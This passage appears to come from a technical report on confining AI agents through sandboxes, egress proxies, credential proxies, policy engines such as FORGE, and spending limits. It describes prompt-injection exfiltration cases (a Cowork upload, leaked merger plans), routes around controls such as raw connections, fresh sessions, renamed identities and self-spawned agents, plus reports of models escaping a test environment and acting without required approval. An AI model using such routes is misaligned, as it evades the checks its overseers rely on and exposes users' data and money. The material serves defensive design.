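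OpenAI's Codex restricts commands in the environment where they already run, using whatever each operating system provides. OpenAI decided against containers and virtual machines because a developer's laptop usually has a personal collection of tools and settings that takes work to recreate inside a container. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found that Codex used Seatbelt on macOS, and on Linux used Landlock for files and seccomp for the network. Codex's source code now uses bubblewrap for the file rules on Linux and keeps Landlock as a backup.

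Sandboxing took longer to reach Windows. Wiesen recalls that when he joined the team in September 2025, Codex had no Windows sandbox. Users either approved nearly every command, including reads, or gave the agent full access. InfoQ's *How OpenAI Built a Secure Windows Sandbox for Codex Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI built its own sandbox because existing Windows mechanisms did not fully meet the needs of coding agents.

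Codex and Claude Code both let commands read files outside the project, which NVIDIA advises against. Even with the network closed, the agent could copy a key from one of those files into the source code, and the key would leave the laptop when the developer published the code. The closed network does give her a chance to catch the leak if she reviews the code before publishing it.

Developers also have to choose which parts of the agent run inside the sandbox. Willison considered putting the whole agent inside but chose to run only its commands there, which stops the agent from modifying its own program and makes the boundary easier to audit. Cowork ended up with a similar design. However, a tool built into the scaffold may then act outside the sandbox, so Willison's instructions for Pi, one of the agents he supports, switch off its built-in tools.

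### What an allowed destination allows

Blocking all network access is the simplest rule to enforce, but many tasks need some access. Control of outgoing traffic (egress control) usually relies on a proxy, a program that receives requests and forwards only the permitted ones. The sandbox removes every other route out, so a program that ignores the proxy settings can't connect to anything outside.

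Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) shows how this works in the sandboxes the company hosts for customers. The customer lists the permitted hosts, and the proxy refuses requests to all others. In Cloudflare's example code, a refused request returns the standard web response 403 ("Forbidden"), which the model reads like any other result.

When a program uses HTTPS, a proxy can normally see the name of the host, but it has to decrypt the traffic to see which page the program requests, what data it sends or whose account it uses. To allow this, Cloudflare creates a certificate authority, which certifies the identity of websites, for each sandbox and makes the sandbox trust it. The proxy can then pose as the destination, read the request and encrypt it again. According to Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026),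 the customer's own code can log, change or cancel each request when the proxy reads it. The code can also add a password or key, so the agent never holds one.

The rules can change while the sandbox is running. In another of Cloudflare's examples, the program allows two hosts, installs the packages it needs and then cuts off network access. This would suit the Lisbon developer. It resembles Schneider's rule against sending anything after reading a file, since the agent does all its downloading before it sees anything confidential. But secrets must stay out of the sandbox until access is cut off, because packages can run their own scripts while they install.

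Anthropic now describes an entry on an allowlist of hosts as a "capability grant", though it used to think of its own list as a filter on destinations. It changed its description after an outsider reported that hidden instructions in a file could make Cowork upload a user's documents to a stranger's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because it checked only the destination, which was on the allowlist because Cowork cannot work without it. In the notation of the previous section, R(E) includes every state that someone could bring about by using an allowed service, with any account.

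Anthropic's fix checks the account a request uses as well as the address it goes to. A second proxy decrypts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests that carry the temporary token issued to that virtual machine. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's server fetch material from elsewhere on the agent's behalf. Anthropic placed this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's request. An agent that gained administrator rights inside the virtual machine could presumably interfere with the proxy.

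The same problem affects much longer lists. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes an optional set of recommended domains for package registries and development tools, with more than 160 entries. These include GitHub and a wildcard that covers every storage bucket at one of Amazon's main storage addresses. A company might want its agent to download from one such bucket, but the wildcard also covers strangers' buckets, some of which may accept uploads. GitLab warns that the domains in the set could be used to leak data and leaves the set off by default.

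Ordinary software poses this risk too, but it mostly uses a service as its programmer intended. InfoQ (2026) argues that an agent differs because it can work out how to exploit whatever a permitted service offers. The danger therefore grows as agents become more capable, even if the list of permitted services, and with it W(E), stays the same.

Several measures limit what an agent can do through an allowed connection. A proxy that decrypts traffic can permit downloads from a registry and refuse uploads. OpenAI configures its own staff's Codex to fetch web pages only from OpenAI's cache. The agent can read a page without contacting the site, so it probably can't use the request to pass data to the site's owner. NVIDIA recommends restricting DNS, the system that translates host names into network addresses, because a program can hide data in the names it looks up.

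GitLab also lets administrators decide whether projects can add to the list of permitted domains. In flexible mode, a project can add domains to the administrator's list, while in strict mode it can only block more domains. No project setting can raise W(E) in strict mode, so an administrator can estimate the worst case without reading every project's configuration file.

### Home-made parts and sandboxes that never start

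Anthropic itself had built the proxy that let Cowork's data out. The company concludes that developers should distrust components they build themselves, since skilled attackers have spent years testing the standard ones.

The lesson is probably right, but the proxy is an awkward example. It worked as intended, but its designers had misjudged what permission to contact a host implies. An older, better-tested proxy with the same allowlist would have passed the same upload. A hypervisor's task is easier in this respect, because it involves keeping two machines apart and doesn't require distinguishing legitimate uploads from illegitimate ones.

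Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in Claude Code that let code run before the user had consented. In the most direct case, a developer downloaded a project whose settings file contained a hook, a command that runs automatically. Claude Code read the settings at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, so an attacker's hook could run before the question appeared. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code ignore a project's settings until the user confirms that they trust the folder.

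A sandbox can also fail to start. GitLab's Duo Agent Platform runs agents as "flows" on a runner, a machine that carries out automated jobs. It wraps each flow in the Anthropic Sandbox Runtime, the open-source version of Claude Code's sandbox. This works only if the runtime is installed and the job has the operating-system privileges to create the private views it needs. Otherwise, by default, GitLab runs the flow with no sandbox. The network rules then have no effect, and the agent can contact any address the runner can.

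GitLab prints a warning in the job's log, but people seldom read the log of a job that succeeded, and GitLab cautions that a flow "can run fine and still be unprotected". Engineers call this failing open. It keeps the work going, which is reasonable for a convenience feature but a poor choice for a security boundary. The owner believes W(E) is small because she wrote a short allowlist, but nothing is enforcing the list.

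Since version 19.6, an administrator can make GitLab fail closed, so that a flow without a sandbox stops with an error. The sandbox itself became generally available much earlier, in version 18.8. Projects can't switch the requirement off, but a project that supplies its own software image or setup script can get around it. GitLab checks only that a command named `srt` exists, and such a project controls which program has that name, so the check doesn't meet Anderson's tamper-proofing requirement. GitLab's documentation suggests adding a firewall outside the job, on the runner's host, where the project's settings don't apply.

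An exemption can have much the same effect for a single command. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a configuration in which certain commands, including GitHub's command-line program, run outside the sandbox with no network filter. Each exemption may be justified, but every exempt command adds everything it can do to R(E).

The best way to catch a missing sandbox is to run a test from inside the agent's environment. GitLab explains how to write a flow that tests the sandbox and prints the results. Such a test might request a page from a host that isn't allowed and try to write outside the permitted folders. Owners would need to repeat it after each change to the image or the runner, since either change can disable the sandbox even if nobody edits a rule.

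### A scale for the strength of enforcement

The word "sandbox" covers everything from a polite convention to a separate machine. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by the developer georgebuilds, proposes a scale for telling them apart. It dates from March 2026 and grades how hard each boundary is to bypass:

| Level | Kind of enforcement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | An unrestricted shell |
| 1 | Cooperative: a program can ignore it | Proxy settings that programs may or may not obey |
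| 2 | Software-enforced: the program can't bypass it, but an operator can reconfigure it | A network proxy that is the only way out |
| 3 | Kernel-enforced: nothing can undo it once it applies | Landlock or seccomp |
| 4 | Structural: the thing to protect is absent from the sandbox | A virtual machine with no network device |

The early Windows version of the Codex sandbox, which Wiesen called advisory, belongs at level 1. Some model output could lift a restriction at level 1, but at higher levels this could happen only if the enforcing software had a flaw.

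The taxonomy applies the scale separately to seven layers of a sandbox, including isolation from the host, files, the network and credentials. A product can be strong in one layer and weak in another. E2B, a service that runs agents' code in microVMs, scores 4 for isolation and 2 for the network, but only 1 for credentials because the agent can read any secret it receives. According to the taxonomy, the most common setup combines a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed credentials, which it describes as "a false sense of security".

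The chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, recommended the scale in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. He explains that the taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if the layers for files, the network and credentials all score at least 2. Neither E2B nor Claude Code passes alone, since both score 1 for credentials. The taxonomy recommends combining products and taking the higher score in each layer. Together, Claude Code and Nono score 3 in all three layers and pass.

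Taking the higher score assumes that both products cover the same processes. That is false if a command is exempt or a tool runs outside the sandbox. The scores are also provisional. The first version was still awaiting community review, and the Coder executive notes that its compilers inferred nearly all the scores from documentation without testing the products. Documentation describes how a sandbox behaves once it has started, so GitLab's runner would earn the same score even when it ran flows without a sandbox. The project supplies a probe that owners can run to check a real installation.

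Cowork leaked files even though it would probably have passed the rule for data theft. Its virtual machine kept most of the user's files out of reach, its credentials stayed outside the virtual machine, and its proxy allowed only listed hosts. The agent didn't bypass any of these controls. The taxonomy scores granularity separately, from 0 to 3, with 2 for an allowlist and 3 for rules for individual resources. Anthropic's fix arguably raised Cowork's granularity score from 2 to 3, while the strength of the boundary stayed about the same.

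## Least-privilege permissions and credentials

Once the Lisbon developer's agent has fixed the dates, she may want it to publish the change on GitHub. Her sandbox then has to allow connections to GitHub, and each request has to carry a token, a string of characters that proves whose account it comes from. The laptop's kernel can keep the agent out of her other folders, but it can't control what GitHub does with a request that carries her token. Nav, Norway's welfare agency, which has its own sandbox for coding agents, points out that a confined agent can still affect everything its token gives it access to, including the default branch, the version of the code that everyone else builds on.

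### One request, from identity to decision

AWS's *Temporal policies*, part of the documentation for its agent-hosting service AgentCore, gives the example of an agent that sells shares. A gateway outside the model receives each tool call, such as a request to sell 200 shares, and passes it to a policy engine, which applies the rules.

1. The engine establishes the identity behind the request, which might be a user or an agent.
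2. It reads the requested action, here `SellShares`, and the resource the action would affect.
3. It reads the arguments, here the name of the stock and the number of shares.
4. It looks for rules that match. In AWS's example, a rule permits the sale only if someone approved the same number of shares in the same stock within the past hour.
5. It allows the call if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. Otherwise it refuses.

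If the agent gets approval to sell 200 shares and then tries to sell 2,000, the engine blocks the sale because the arguments don't match the approval. A rule that checked only the tool's name would allow the sale.

The first step works best if the agent doesn't share its user's login. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026), Madelein van der Hout of the research firm Forrester says that AgentCore can give an agent its own identity, then restrict and record what it does.

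Permissions may need to identify resources more narrowly than by database. AWS introduced an access-control system called TOLAP with the example of an agent that queries a clinical database to answer a question about a group of patients. The agent has permission to call the tool, and its credentials have the right scope, but neither check determines which patients' records the tool may return. TOLAP therefore applies permissions to individual objects.

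### Narrowing what a credential allows

Most agents start with far more access than they need. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026) observes that a production script that reads a log file generally has the same permissions as one that deletes it, because the permissions come from the account that runs the script. A reviewer can catch the deletion if a person wrote the script in advance, but an agent may write it a second before running it, which leaves no time for review.

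AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, wrote in November 2026 that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, and Observer reports that he expects many jobs to need fewer. For the Lisbon developer, the difference might look like this:

| Limit | Her own token | A token for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Anything her account can do, including deleting repositories | Read code and push commits |
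| Resource | Every repository she can open | The repository with the monthly report |
| Time | Until it expires or she revokes it | Until the run ends |

An agent can delete every repository within a few minutes, so an early expiry on its token does little to limit what the agent can do during a run. Early expiry mainly protects against someone who steals the token and tries to use it later. Limiting the actions and resources the token covers reduces the damage in both cases.

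Some tools limit individual operations instead of the token. AWS's Trusted Remote Execution, or Rex, runs scripts in a small language with no built-in access to the operating system. A script has to go through Rex to open a file or contact a server, and Rex checks each operation against a policy before allowing it.

Nav's sandbox lets the agent commit and branch freely, but blocks it from merging a pull request, deleting a repository, creating a release or running about sixty other subcommands that need a human. It also blocks any future subcommands that its table doesn't list. Refusing by default is sensible, but if the agent can read the token, it could use a few lines of Python to send GitHub the same request without running the blocked command.

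### Keeping the real credential outside the sandbox

A credential proxy lets an agent use a credential without seeing it. Strands Box, AWS's sandbox, gives the agent a placeholder for each API key (a password that one program uses to identify itself to another) that its owner has configured. The agent puts the placeholder in its request, and the network gateway swaps in the real key as the request leaves. Requests to AWS need a cryptographic signature instead of a key, so the gateway signs them. Help Net Security notes that an agent that prints all its environment variables, where secrets are often kept, finds only placeholders for those keys.

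Nono, the open-source sandbox that relies on kernel features, uses a placeholder called a "phantom credential". Its co-creator Luke Hinds told Help Net Security that a trusted proxy outside the sandbox fetches the real credential from secure storage, such as the operating system's keychain or a password manager. The proxy inserts it only into requests to the approved service. Nono also gives each tool call its own file access and allowed network destinations, and these permissions expire when the call finishes. Willison's external sandboxes can replace credentials similarly.

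The proxy has to check the destination before it inserts the key. Otherwise, an agent could send a request to an attacker's server and the proxy would add the real key.

With placeholders, the attacker in Anthropic's phishing exercise would have obtained strings that are useless outside the sandbox. This assumes the owner had configured the proxy for those credentials and left no other copy on the machine.

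A placeholder stops the agent from giving the key away, but the agent can still use the key through the proxy. If the real key can delete a customer database, the agent can send a deletion request through the proxy. Owners therefore need credentials with narrow permissions as well as a proxy.

### When every step is permitted

The main objection to relying on permissions is that they limit which actions an agent can take, but not the purposes those actions serve. For example, an agent that summarises documents needs permission to read files and send email. If a supplier's document contains a hidden instruction to email the company's merger plans to an outside address, the agent can comply using only those two permissions.

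Removing either permission would prevent the leak but make the agent useless for its job. The alternative is to decide whether to allow a request based on what happened earlier. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) compares two AWS policy languages. Cedar evaluates one request at a time and always returns the same decision for the same request. Dogwood, which Strands Box uses, adds conditions about the agent's past actions. A rule can require that something happened within a certain period, count how often it happened, or keep a running total.

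With Dogwood, an owner can let an agent publish code only after its tests pass. In an AWS demonstration, an agent that responds to technical incidents may post to Slack up to three times in ten minutes. According to Help Net Security, the fourth post gets a refusal that names the rule, so the agent can tell it should wait. This is more useful than the ambiguous errors that a kernel sandbox often returns.

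Rules that depend on an agent's past actions are easy to get subtly wrong. InfoQ describes a rule that caps transfers at $5,000 by adding up completed ones. If an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment, none has completed when the engine checks the others, so it allows all three. Changing one word of the rule, so that it adds up requested transfers instead, would block the third.

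### FORGE and the flow of private data

Dogwood can express "no email to outsiders after reading customer data", but in a system with several agents, this rule may unnecessarily block one agent's email because another agent read the data, even if the sender never received any of it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) presents FORGE, a policy engine that tracks which events could have influenced which others.

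FORGE treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything. It records each message, tool call and tool result as an event, and links it to the earlier events that may have influenced it. It links a model's output to every message in the prompt, because FORGE can't determine which ones the model used. The linked events form a graph, and the rules are written in Datalog, a logic programming language.

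The rule against the leak, in ordinary logical notation, is

Deny(a) ← ExternalSend(a) ∧ Tainted(a) ∧ HasSecret(a)

FORGE blocks action a if it sends something to an outside recipient, untrusted material may have influenced it, and it may carry confidential data. Two more rules define the middle condition:

Tainted(e) ← UntrustedInput(e)

Tainted(e) ← DependsOn(e, e′) ∧ Tainted(e′)

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, so the label spreads along a chain of dependencies of any length. HasSecret works the same way, starting from confidential files.

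When the agent tries to send the merger plans, FORGE suspends the call. It waits until the graph contains everything the call depends on, then collects facts about the email, the user's verified identity and the relevant part of the graph. The graph links the email back to both the supplier's document and the confidential file, so the rule applies. FORGE blocks the email and gives the agent a reason. It would block the email even if another rule permitted it.

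FORGE would allow an outside email based only on the supplier's document, and would let the agent send the merger plans to a colleague. But because every output depends on the whole prompt, an agent that has read both files can't email a client even the office's opening hours. FORGE is designed to err this way because missing a link between an input and an output could leak a secret.

Palumbo and colleagues prove that FORGE enforces its policy if it intercepts every relevant action before the action takes effect and its recorded facts are accurate. The first condition is Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor check every access. FORGE wraps the functions that agent frameworks use to call tools and common web request libraries, so it doesn't intercept a raw network connection opened by the agent's code. Strands Box addresses this weakness with a kernel sandbox around its checkpoints.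 According to Help Net Security, Marc Brooker, who wrote AWS's companion post on the design, said the sandbox is meant to ensure that nothing leaves except through the policy layer.

### What the FORGE tests found

Palumbo and colleagues compared agents with and without FORGE. The agents without it still had other defences. In the email test, for example, their prompt included an instruction not to leak data. In AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, the system repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

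| Test | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Email agent: attacks that leaked data, in 5 trials | 5 | 0 |
| Drug-safety agents: unauthorised database queries, in 15 trials | 40 | 0 |
| AgentDojo: successful attacks | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Airline customer service: tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail customer service: tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |

Five trials are very few, and the email agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model that acted on an injected story about a compulsory compliance audit. A newer model might well have refused, so the five leaks without FORGE are weak evidence about agents in general. The absence of leaks with FORGE is more informative, because FORGE would block the same email from any model. The agent also completed the harmless version of its task in all five trials, both with and without FORGE.

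The drug-safety system uses several agents to look for links between medicines and health problems. Its policy required an agent to get a supervisor's approval before querying the US Food and Drug Administration's database of drug labels. Without FORGE, agents generally skipped this step. With it, their queries were refused, so they requested approval and tried again. The agents reached the correct answer in all 15 trials in both conditions, but the mean time per trial rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds with FORGE.

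A policy engine can improve customer service results even though it only removes options, because the benchmark requires agents to follow company rules on matters such as refunds and cancellations, and a refusal with a reason gives the agent a chance to correct its mistake. In the airline cases where FORGE blocked at least one action, average success rose by 31.1 percentage points. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE than without it.

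AgentDojo is the largest of the attack tests, with 949 attacked runs in each of five rounds. The policy that reduced successful attacks to 0.9% checks whether the user asked for an action's effect and where the action's target came from. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. These runs used GPT-4o, another old model, so both rates might differ with newer models.

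AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent attempts the attacker's action, even if FORGE blocks it. Without those cases, the success rate was 0.2%. All the remaining successes involved the agent's final reply to the user, which FORGE did not check in this test.

### Where the record ends

A written reply can do harm without a further tool call. Suppose an agent with no access to the company's bank account reads a fraudulent invoice and tells its user it is genuine. The user then pays it using her own access. A policy engine could block every reply that untrusted material may have influenced, but then the agent could never summarise a supplier's document.

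An agent can also gain indirect access through software that acts on its output. For example, it may have permission to edit a project's build instructions, which a server then carries out with access the agent never had. Similarly, GitLab points out that each service on an allowlist extends the agent's reach, because an agent that takes over the service can use its connections.

One remedy is to check the output before anyone relies on it. In a case study with Microsoft's coding agent Copilot Chat, Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to block the agent from publishing code until scanners had checked every recent edit for security flaws and secrets. The rule guarantees the scans run, but the scanners will still miss flaws they can't recognise.

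The record of past actions may also be incomplete. AgentCore's rules use only events from the current session, and AWS warns that the caller supplies the session's identifier. A new session starts with an empty history, so an agent could copy customer data into a file in one session and send it out in the next without triggering a rule that checks for an earlier read. The rule limits what the agent can do only if the agent can't choose its own session and can't carry data between sessions.

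Each AgentCore condition can cover at most the previous 24 hours, and a session's history does not extend to other AWS accounts or regions. The problem is broader for large companies. Van der Hout told Observer that their agents will run across different clouds and applications, and that she doesn't think the industry has fully solved how to govern them as one environment.

### Writing a policy for an open-ended task

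Somebody has to write the rules for all these systems. Brooker (2026) argues that people use agents because they don't know the steps in advance. If they did, they could use a fixed workflow, which would be faster and cheaper. The same uncertainty makes it hard to list the permissions an agent will need. The Lisbon developer might reasonably give her agent access to the project folder and then find that the wrong dates come from a settings file in another repository.

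If a user's policy is too narrow, the agent stops and asks for more access, perhaps several times. If the policy is broad enough to cover everything the agent is likely to need, it grants permissions the agent doesn't use in most runs. A separate policy for each task would fit better, but few people would write a new one for every request.

A language model could write the policy. Palumbo and colleagues let users describe a policy in ordinary English and have a model translate it into Datalog. They caution that the model may omit a condition, misstate one or invent a rule that the description doesn't support, so they check that every requirement in the description has a rule and that every rule is based on a requirement. The owner then finalizes the policy before the agent starts.

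Conseca has a model write a policy for each task as the task arrives. The engine can enforce that policy strictly, but nothing guarantees that the policy matches what the user wanted. If the model misunderstands the request, it could write a rule that permits the wrong action, and the engine would apply that rule as written. The protection therefore depends partly on the model's judgement. The model makes that judgement before the agent acts, and if it sees only the user's request, a poisoned document can't influence it.

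Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a preview service from AWS in which a model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and logs of tool calls. Automated reasoning, which uses logic to work out what a set of rules implies, then flags conflicts and finds ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Before accepting a change, the company's staff can see which past calls it would have blocked. The service then deploys the approved rules to AgentCore or Strands Box.

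Reviewing permission rules is probably a better use of human attention than approving individual commands, because rules change less often and each decision covers many actions. Rules based on an agent's logs may be too permissive, because the logs record what the agent did, which may be more than it needed to do. If an agent habitually opens whole customer records to find a postcode, a policy based on its logs could allow it to continue.

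AWS has argued that policies can control agents at scale only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agents. Cedar suits this aim because tools can formally analyse its rules. But InfoQ reported in August 2026 that those tools don't support Dogwood's conditions about past actions, so a policy set that includes such conditions can't be formally analysed. An owner who wants to stop permitted actions from combining into harm may therefore have to give up some ways of checking the policy.

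### What existing permission systems enforce and prove

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 research proposals and open-source systems that let users set permissions for agents. It assesses them on three qualities: little work for the user, a formal basis for the rules, and deterministic enforcement, meaning that no model judges whether an action complies. Twelve systems reduce the user's work, eleven have formal rules and twelve enforce their rules deterministically, but none fully achieves all three.

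The obstacle seems to be writing the policies. Systems usually reduce users' work by letting them write rules in plain language or by having a model predict the rules, and both methods make it harder to give the rules a formal basis. Of the twelve systems that reduce users' work, five enforce their rules deterministically and two have formal rules, but none does both.

None of the 21 comes with a proof that its enforcement code is correct. Michael and Roesner note that FORGE includes a formal analysis of its design, but that nobody has verified its code. A bug in the wrapper around a tool could let a forbidden action through even if the proof about the design is sound. They consider verification worth the effort, partly because enforcement code is a relatively small part of an agent.

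Between late May and early June 2026, the researchers also tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Four of them relied at least partly on asking the user. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though its "Needs approval" setting was on. When questioned, Claude said it had inferred permission from the prompt. A model's account of its own product is weak evidence, but the browser's log also showed that the system had marked the call as not needing approval.

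In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, users had to approve every action covered by a permission. In agent mode, where the model controls a remote browser, Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for that browser, and the agent opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode required for access to email.

New Claude Cowork sessions started without the folder permissions of earlier ones, but an old session kept its permissions if the user reopened it. The only ways Michael and Roesner found to revoke those permissions permanently were to use the operating system's own controls, where available, or to uninstall the app.

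## Spending limits and rate limits

A permission usually determines whether an agent may do something, but not how many times. In *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, Malhotra (2026), who works at Anthropic, describes an agent there that was cleaning up jobs on shared machines that it believed nobody needed. One step in its selection returned nothing, which removed the filter, so the selection matched every job. The agent deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds, affecting roughly 20 engineers. Some were long training jobs, and they may not all have saved their progress.

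The agent was using Malhotra's own access token, which permitted every one of those deletions. Removing the permission to delete would have prevented the accident, but a person would then have had to do the routine cleaning. Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the agent after a few tens of workloads. At the rate it was deleting them, the agent would have reached a limit of 30 an hour in about 14 seconds. A purchasing agent with a similar bug could run up a bill just as fast.

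### Who counts and who refuses

A limit requires a counter and a component that blocks further requests once the count is too high. In the table, "tokens" are the small units of text that companies use to measure and charge for model use.

| Limit | Who counts and refuses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Per transaction | The card issuer or payment service | Many payments just under the cap |
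| Per period | The card issuer or payment service | A fresh allowance each period |
| Per recipient | The payment service | Payments to more recipients |
| Prepaid balance | The company that holds the balance | Losing the whole balance at once, or more if it tops up automatically |
| Cloud quota | The cloud provider, which counts machines or other resources in use | Running expensive machines for a long time |
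| Tokens | The model provider | Costs at every other service |
| Disruptive actions | A proxy, or the system that carries out the action | A single very harmful action |

A per-transaction cap is the easiest spending limit to enforce because the issuer needs to know only the amount of the current payment. Most other limits require a record of earlier payments. A cloud quota limits how much an agent uses at any moment, but not how much it spends in total. Eight machines at 30 dollars an hour each cost 17,280 dollars over three days without exceeding a quota of eight machines.

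Card issuers can also restrict where the money goes. Highnote's *Spend rules*, written for companies that issue cards, explains how to block airline tickets or allow only fuel by merchant category code. Visa offers businesses similar rules, as well as limits on location and business hours. Visa notes that the controls on its commercial cards apply only to payments that pass through its own network. An agent that also has a bank login could avoid them by paying directly from the bank account.

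A cap on payments to each recipient doesn't limit an agent's total spending if recipients can be added. If an agent may pay each supplier 100 dollars a day, every new supplier raises the total it can spend by 100 dollars a day. Dakota, a payments company, therefore lets customers add a recipient only if the rule also caps the total amount or number of payments.

Deletions raise the same problem. After the accident at Anthropic, a neighbouring team capped deletions per hour, counting each kind of resource and each namespace (a named section of the cluster) separately. If the 200 workloads had been spread evenly over 20 namespaces, a cap of ten per namespace would have allowed every deletion. Only a cap on each caller's total would have stopped them.

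### Budgets in prompts, scaffolds and alerts

A user can also write "spend no more than 100 dollars" in the prompt. The model then has to track its own spending, and it may make arithmetic mistakes or follow an injected instruction to ignore the budget. Malhotra reports that a sentence of guidance in his team's instruction files works about 80% of the time. A budget written in the prompt doesn't limit the loss when the model fails to keep to it.

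A spending counter in the scaffold is firmer, provided the agent can't edit it, but it misses purchases that the agent's own code makes directly with a working key. A second copy of the scaffold may also start its count from zero. A cap enforced by the payment service, or by a proxy that holds the only key, avoids both gaps. AWS's Strands Box can enforce such a cap, and Help Net Security gives the example of $100 a day for a payments interface.

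Each action also has to be counted against the right agent. Malhotra warns that an agent that can choose its own name could exhaust the allowance for "Sachin" and carry on as "Sachin two". At Anthropic, a proxy beside each session attaches an identity that the agent can't change, and any jobs the agent starts inherit it. The neighbouring team's deletion cap has an emergency override, but it doesn't work inside an agent's session, so the agent can only ask a person to run the command.

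A billing alert notifies the owner after money has been spent, possibly hours later, and the spending continues until somebody acts. Alerts can still catch problems that a cap misses. Malhotra's team tracked how many investigations into failed tests one agent opened each hour. One morning the number rose far above normal, and the system paged an engineer. Each investigation looked reasonable by itself, but dozens of the failures came from a single infrastructure fault. The team instructed the agent to look for a shared cause first, and it did so the next time.

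### Tying a payment to an amount, a merchant and a time

Payment companies are building authorisations specifically for agents. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the protocol is now at version 0.2, and work to standardise it continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for secure sign-in standards. In late July, Lumar (2026), a company that checks whether websites are ready for agents, listed AP2 as in early pilots, with no verified production use by third parties.

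In AP2, a user gives an agent authority through a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what it may buy and pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out who has to check it, and AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the conditions it can contain. A sample purchase of trainers, with the user away, goes like this:

1. The shopping agent drafts an "open" mandate. It allows payments of up to 200 dollars to one named merchant and expires after an hour.
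2. A screen run by ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows the user these conditions. She approves them, for example with her fingerprint, and the software signs the mandate.
3. The agent finds trainers for 199 dollars. The merchant signs the details of the order, and the agent signs a "closed" mandate for exactly that order.
4. The credential provider, which holds the user's payment details, compares the closed mandate with her conditions. If they match, it issues a credential for the purchase.
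5. The merchant checks the order against the user's conditions, and its payment processor checks that the credential covers this order.

All the checking has to happen in deterministic code, even at a company that uses a language model to handle its messages, so no output of the shopping agent can raise the limit from 200 dollars to 2,000 after step 2. The agent can raise it before then because it drafts the conditions, and a user who approves them without reading might sign a far broader mandate than she meant to. Both sides must also interpret the number in the same way. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but its own example of that condition uses 100.50. Software that confused dollars with cents would set the cap wrong by a factor of a hundred.

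For repeat purchases, a mandate can add a frequency, a maximum number of payments and a total budget. The sample mandate for the trainers has no total. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* states that, because of the checks, "the worst-case financial and logical impacts are strictly bounded". But AP2 relies mainly on the agent to obey a rule against using one mandate for several orders, and an agent influenced by an injected prompt may well ignore that rule. Credential providers, card networks and processors may reject the extra orders, but they don't have to. If none did, five orders for the same trainers would cost 995 dollars, though each would be within the 200-dollar cap.

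Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) describes an instruction that the agent registers after the customer verifies her identity. The instruction must include a maximum amount, a currency and an end time, and can include a preferred merchant. To pay, the agent must request card credentials under that instruction and state the merchant and the exact amount. Visa checks the agent's signature against a registry when it receives the request. The credentials replace the real card number, and Visa describes them as bound to one agent, so a thief should not be able to use them elsewhere. Developers need Visa's approval before they can make live payments.

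The agent can also ask Visa to change the spending limit and submit evidence that the customer has verified her identity. How well the limit constrains the agent therefore depends on how well Visa checks that evidence.

### From a daily cap to a total loss

A daily cap doesn't by itself tell an owner how much she could lose. Let n be the number of agents, c the daily cap for each, and d the number of days before somebody notices a fault and stops them. Then

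greatest loss = n × c × d

If 20 agents can each spend up to 100 dollars a day and a problem is detected after three days, the maximum loss is 20 × 100 × 3 = 6,000 dollars, though refunds might recover some of it. A lower cap reduces this maximum, as does an alert that leads to earlier detection.

The figure is based on each agent spending at most 100 dollars in any 24 hours. Many caps reset at midnight instead. The period from noon on Monday to noon on Thursday includes parts of four calendar days, so each agent could spend its daily allowance four times, and the total loss could reach 8,000 dollars. If each agent instead has a prepaid balance of 150 dollars and no automatic top-up, the total loss cannot exceed 3,000 dollars, even if nobody checks for a month.

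The formula also holds only if n is fixed. If an agent can start other agents, and each gets its own allowance, the total has no upper limit. Anthropic's inherited identities deal with this by counting the actions of any new jobs as those of the agent that started them.

With a shared cap, the greatest possible loss doesn't depend on the number of agents. If 20 agents together may spend 100 dollars a day, they can lose at most 300 dollars in three days. But that averages only 5 dollars per agent each day, and one faulty agent could spend the full 100 dollars early in the day, leaving the other 19 unable to buy anything. Using both individual and shared caps is probably better in most cases. With daily caps of 100 dollars for each agent and 500 dollars for the group, the greatest loss in three days is 1,500 dollars, and it takes at least five faulty agents to use up the group's daily budget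 and stop the rest from buying anything.

### Requests that arrive together

A shared cap works only if the counter handles simultaneous requests correctly. The rule that counted only completed transfers, and so allowed three at once, had a version of this problem. An AP2 verifier checks a budget in a similar order. It adds the requested amount to the running total, compares the result with the maximum, and updates the total after approval.

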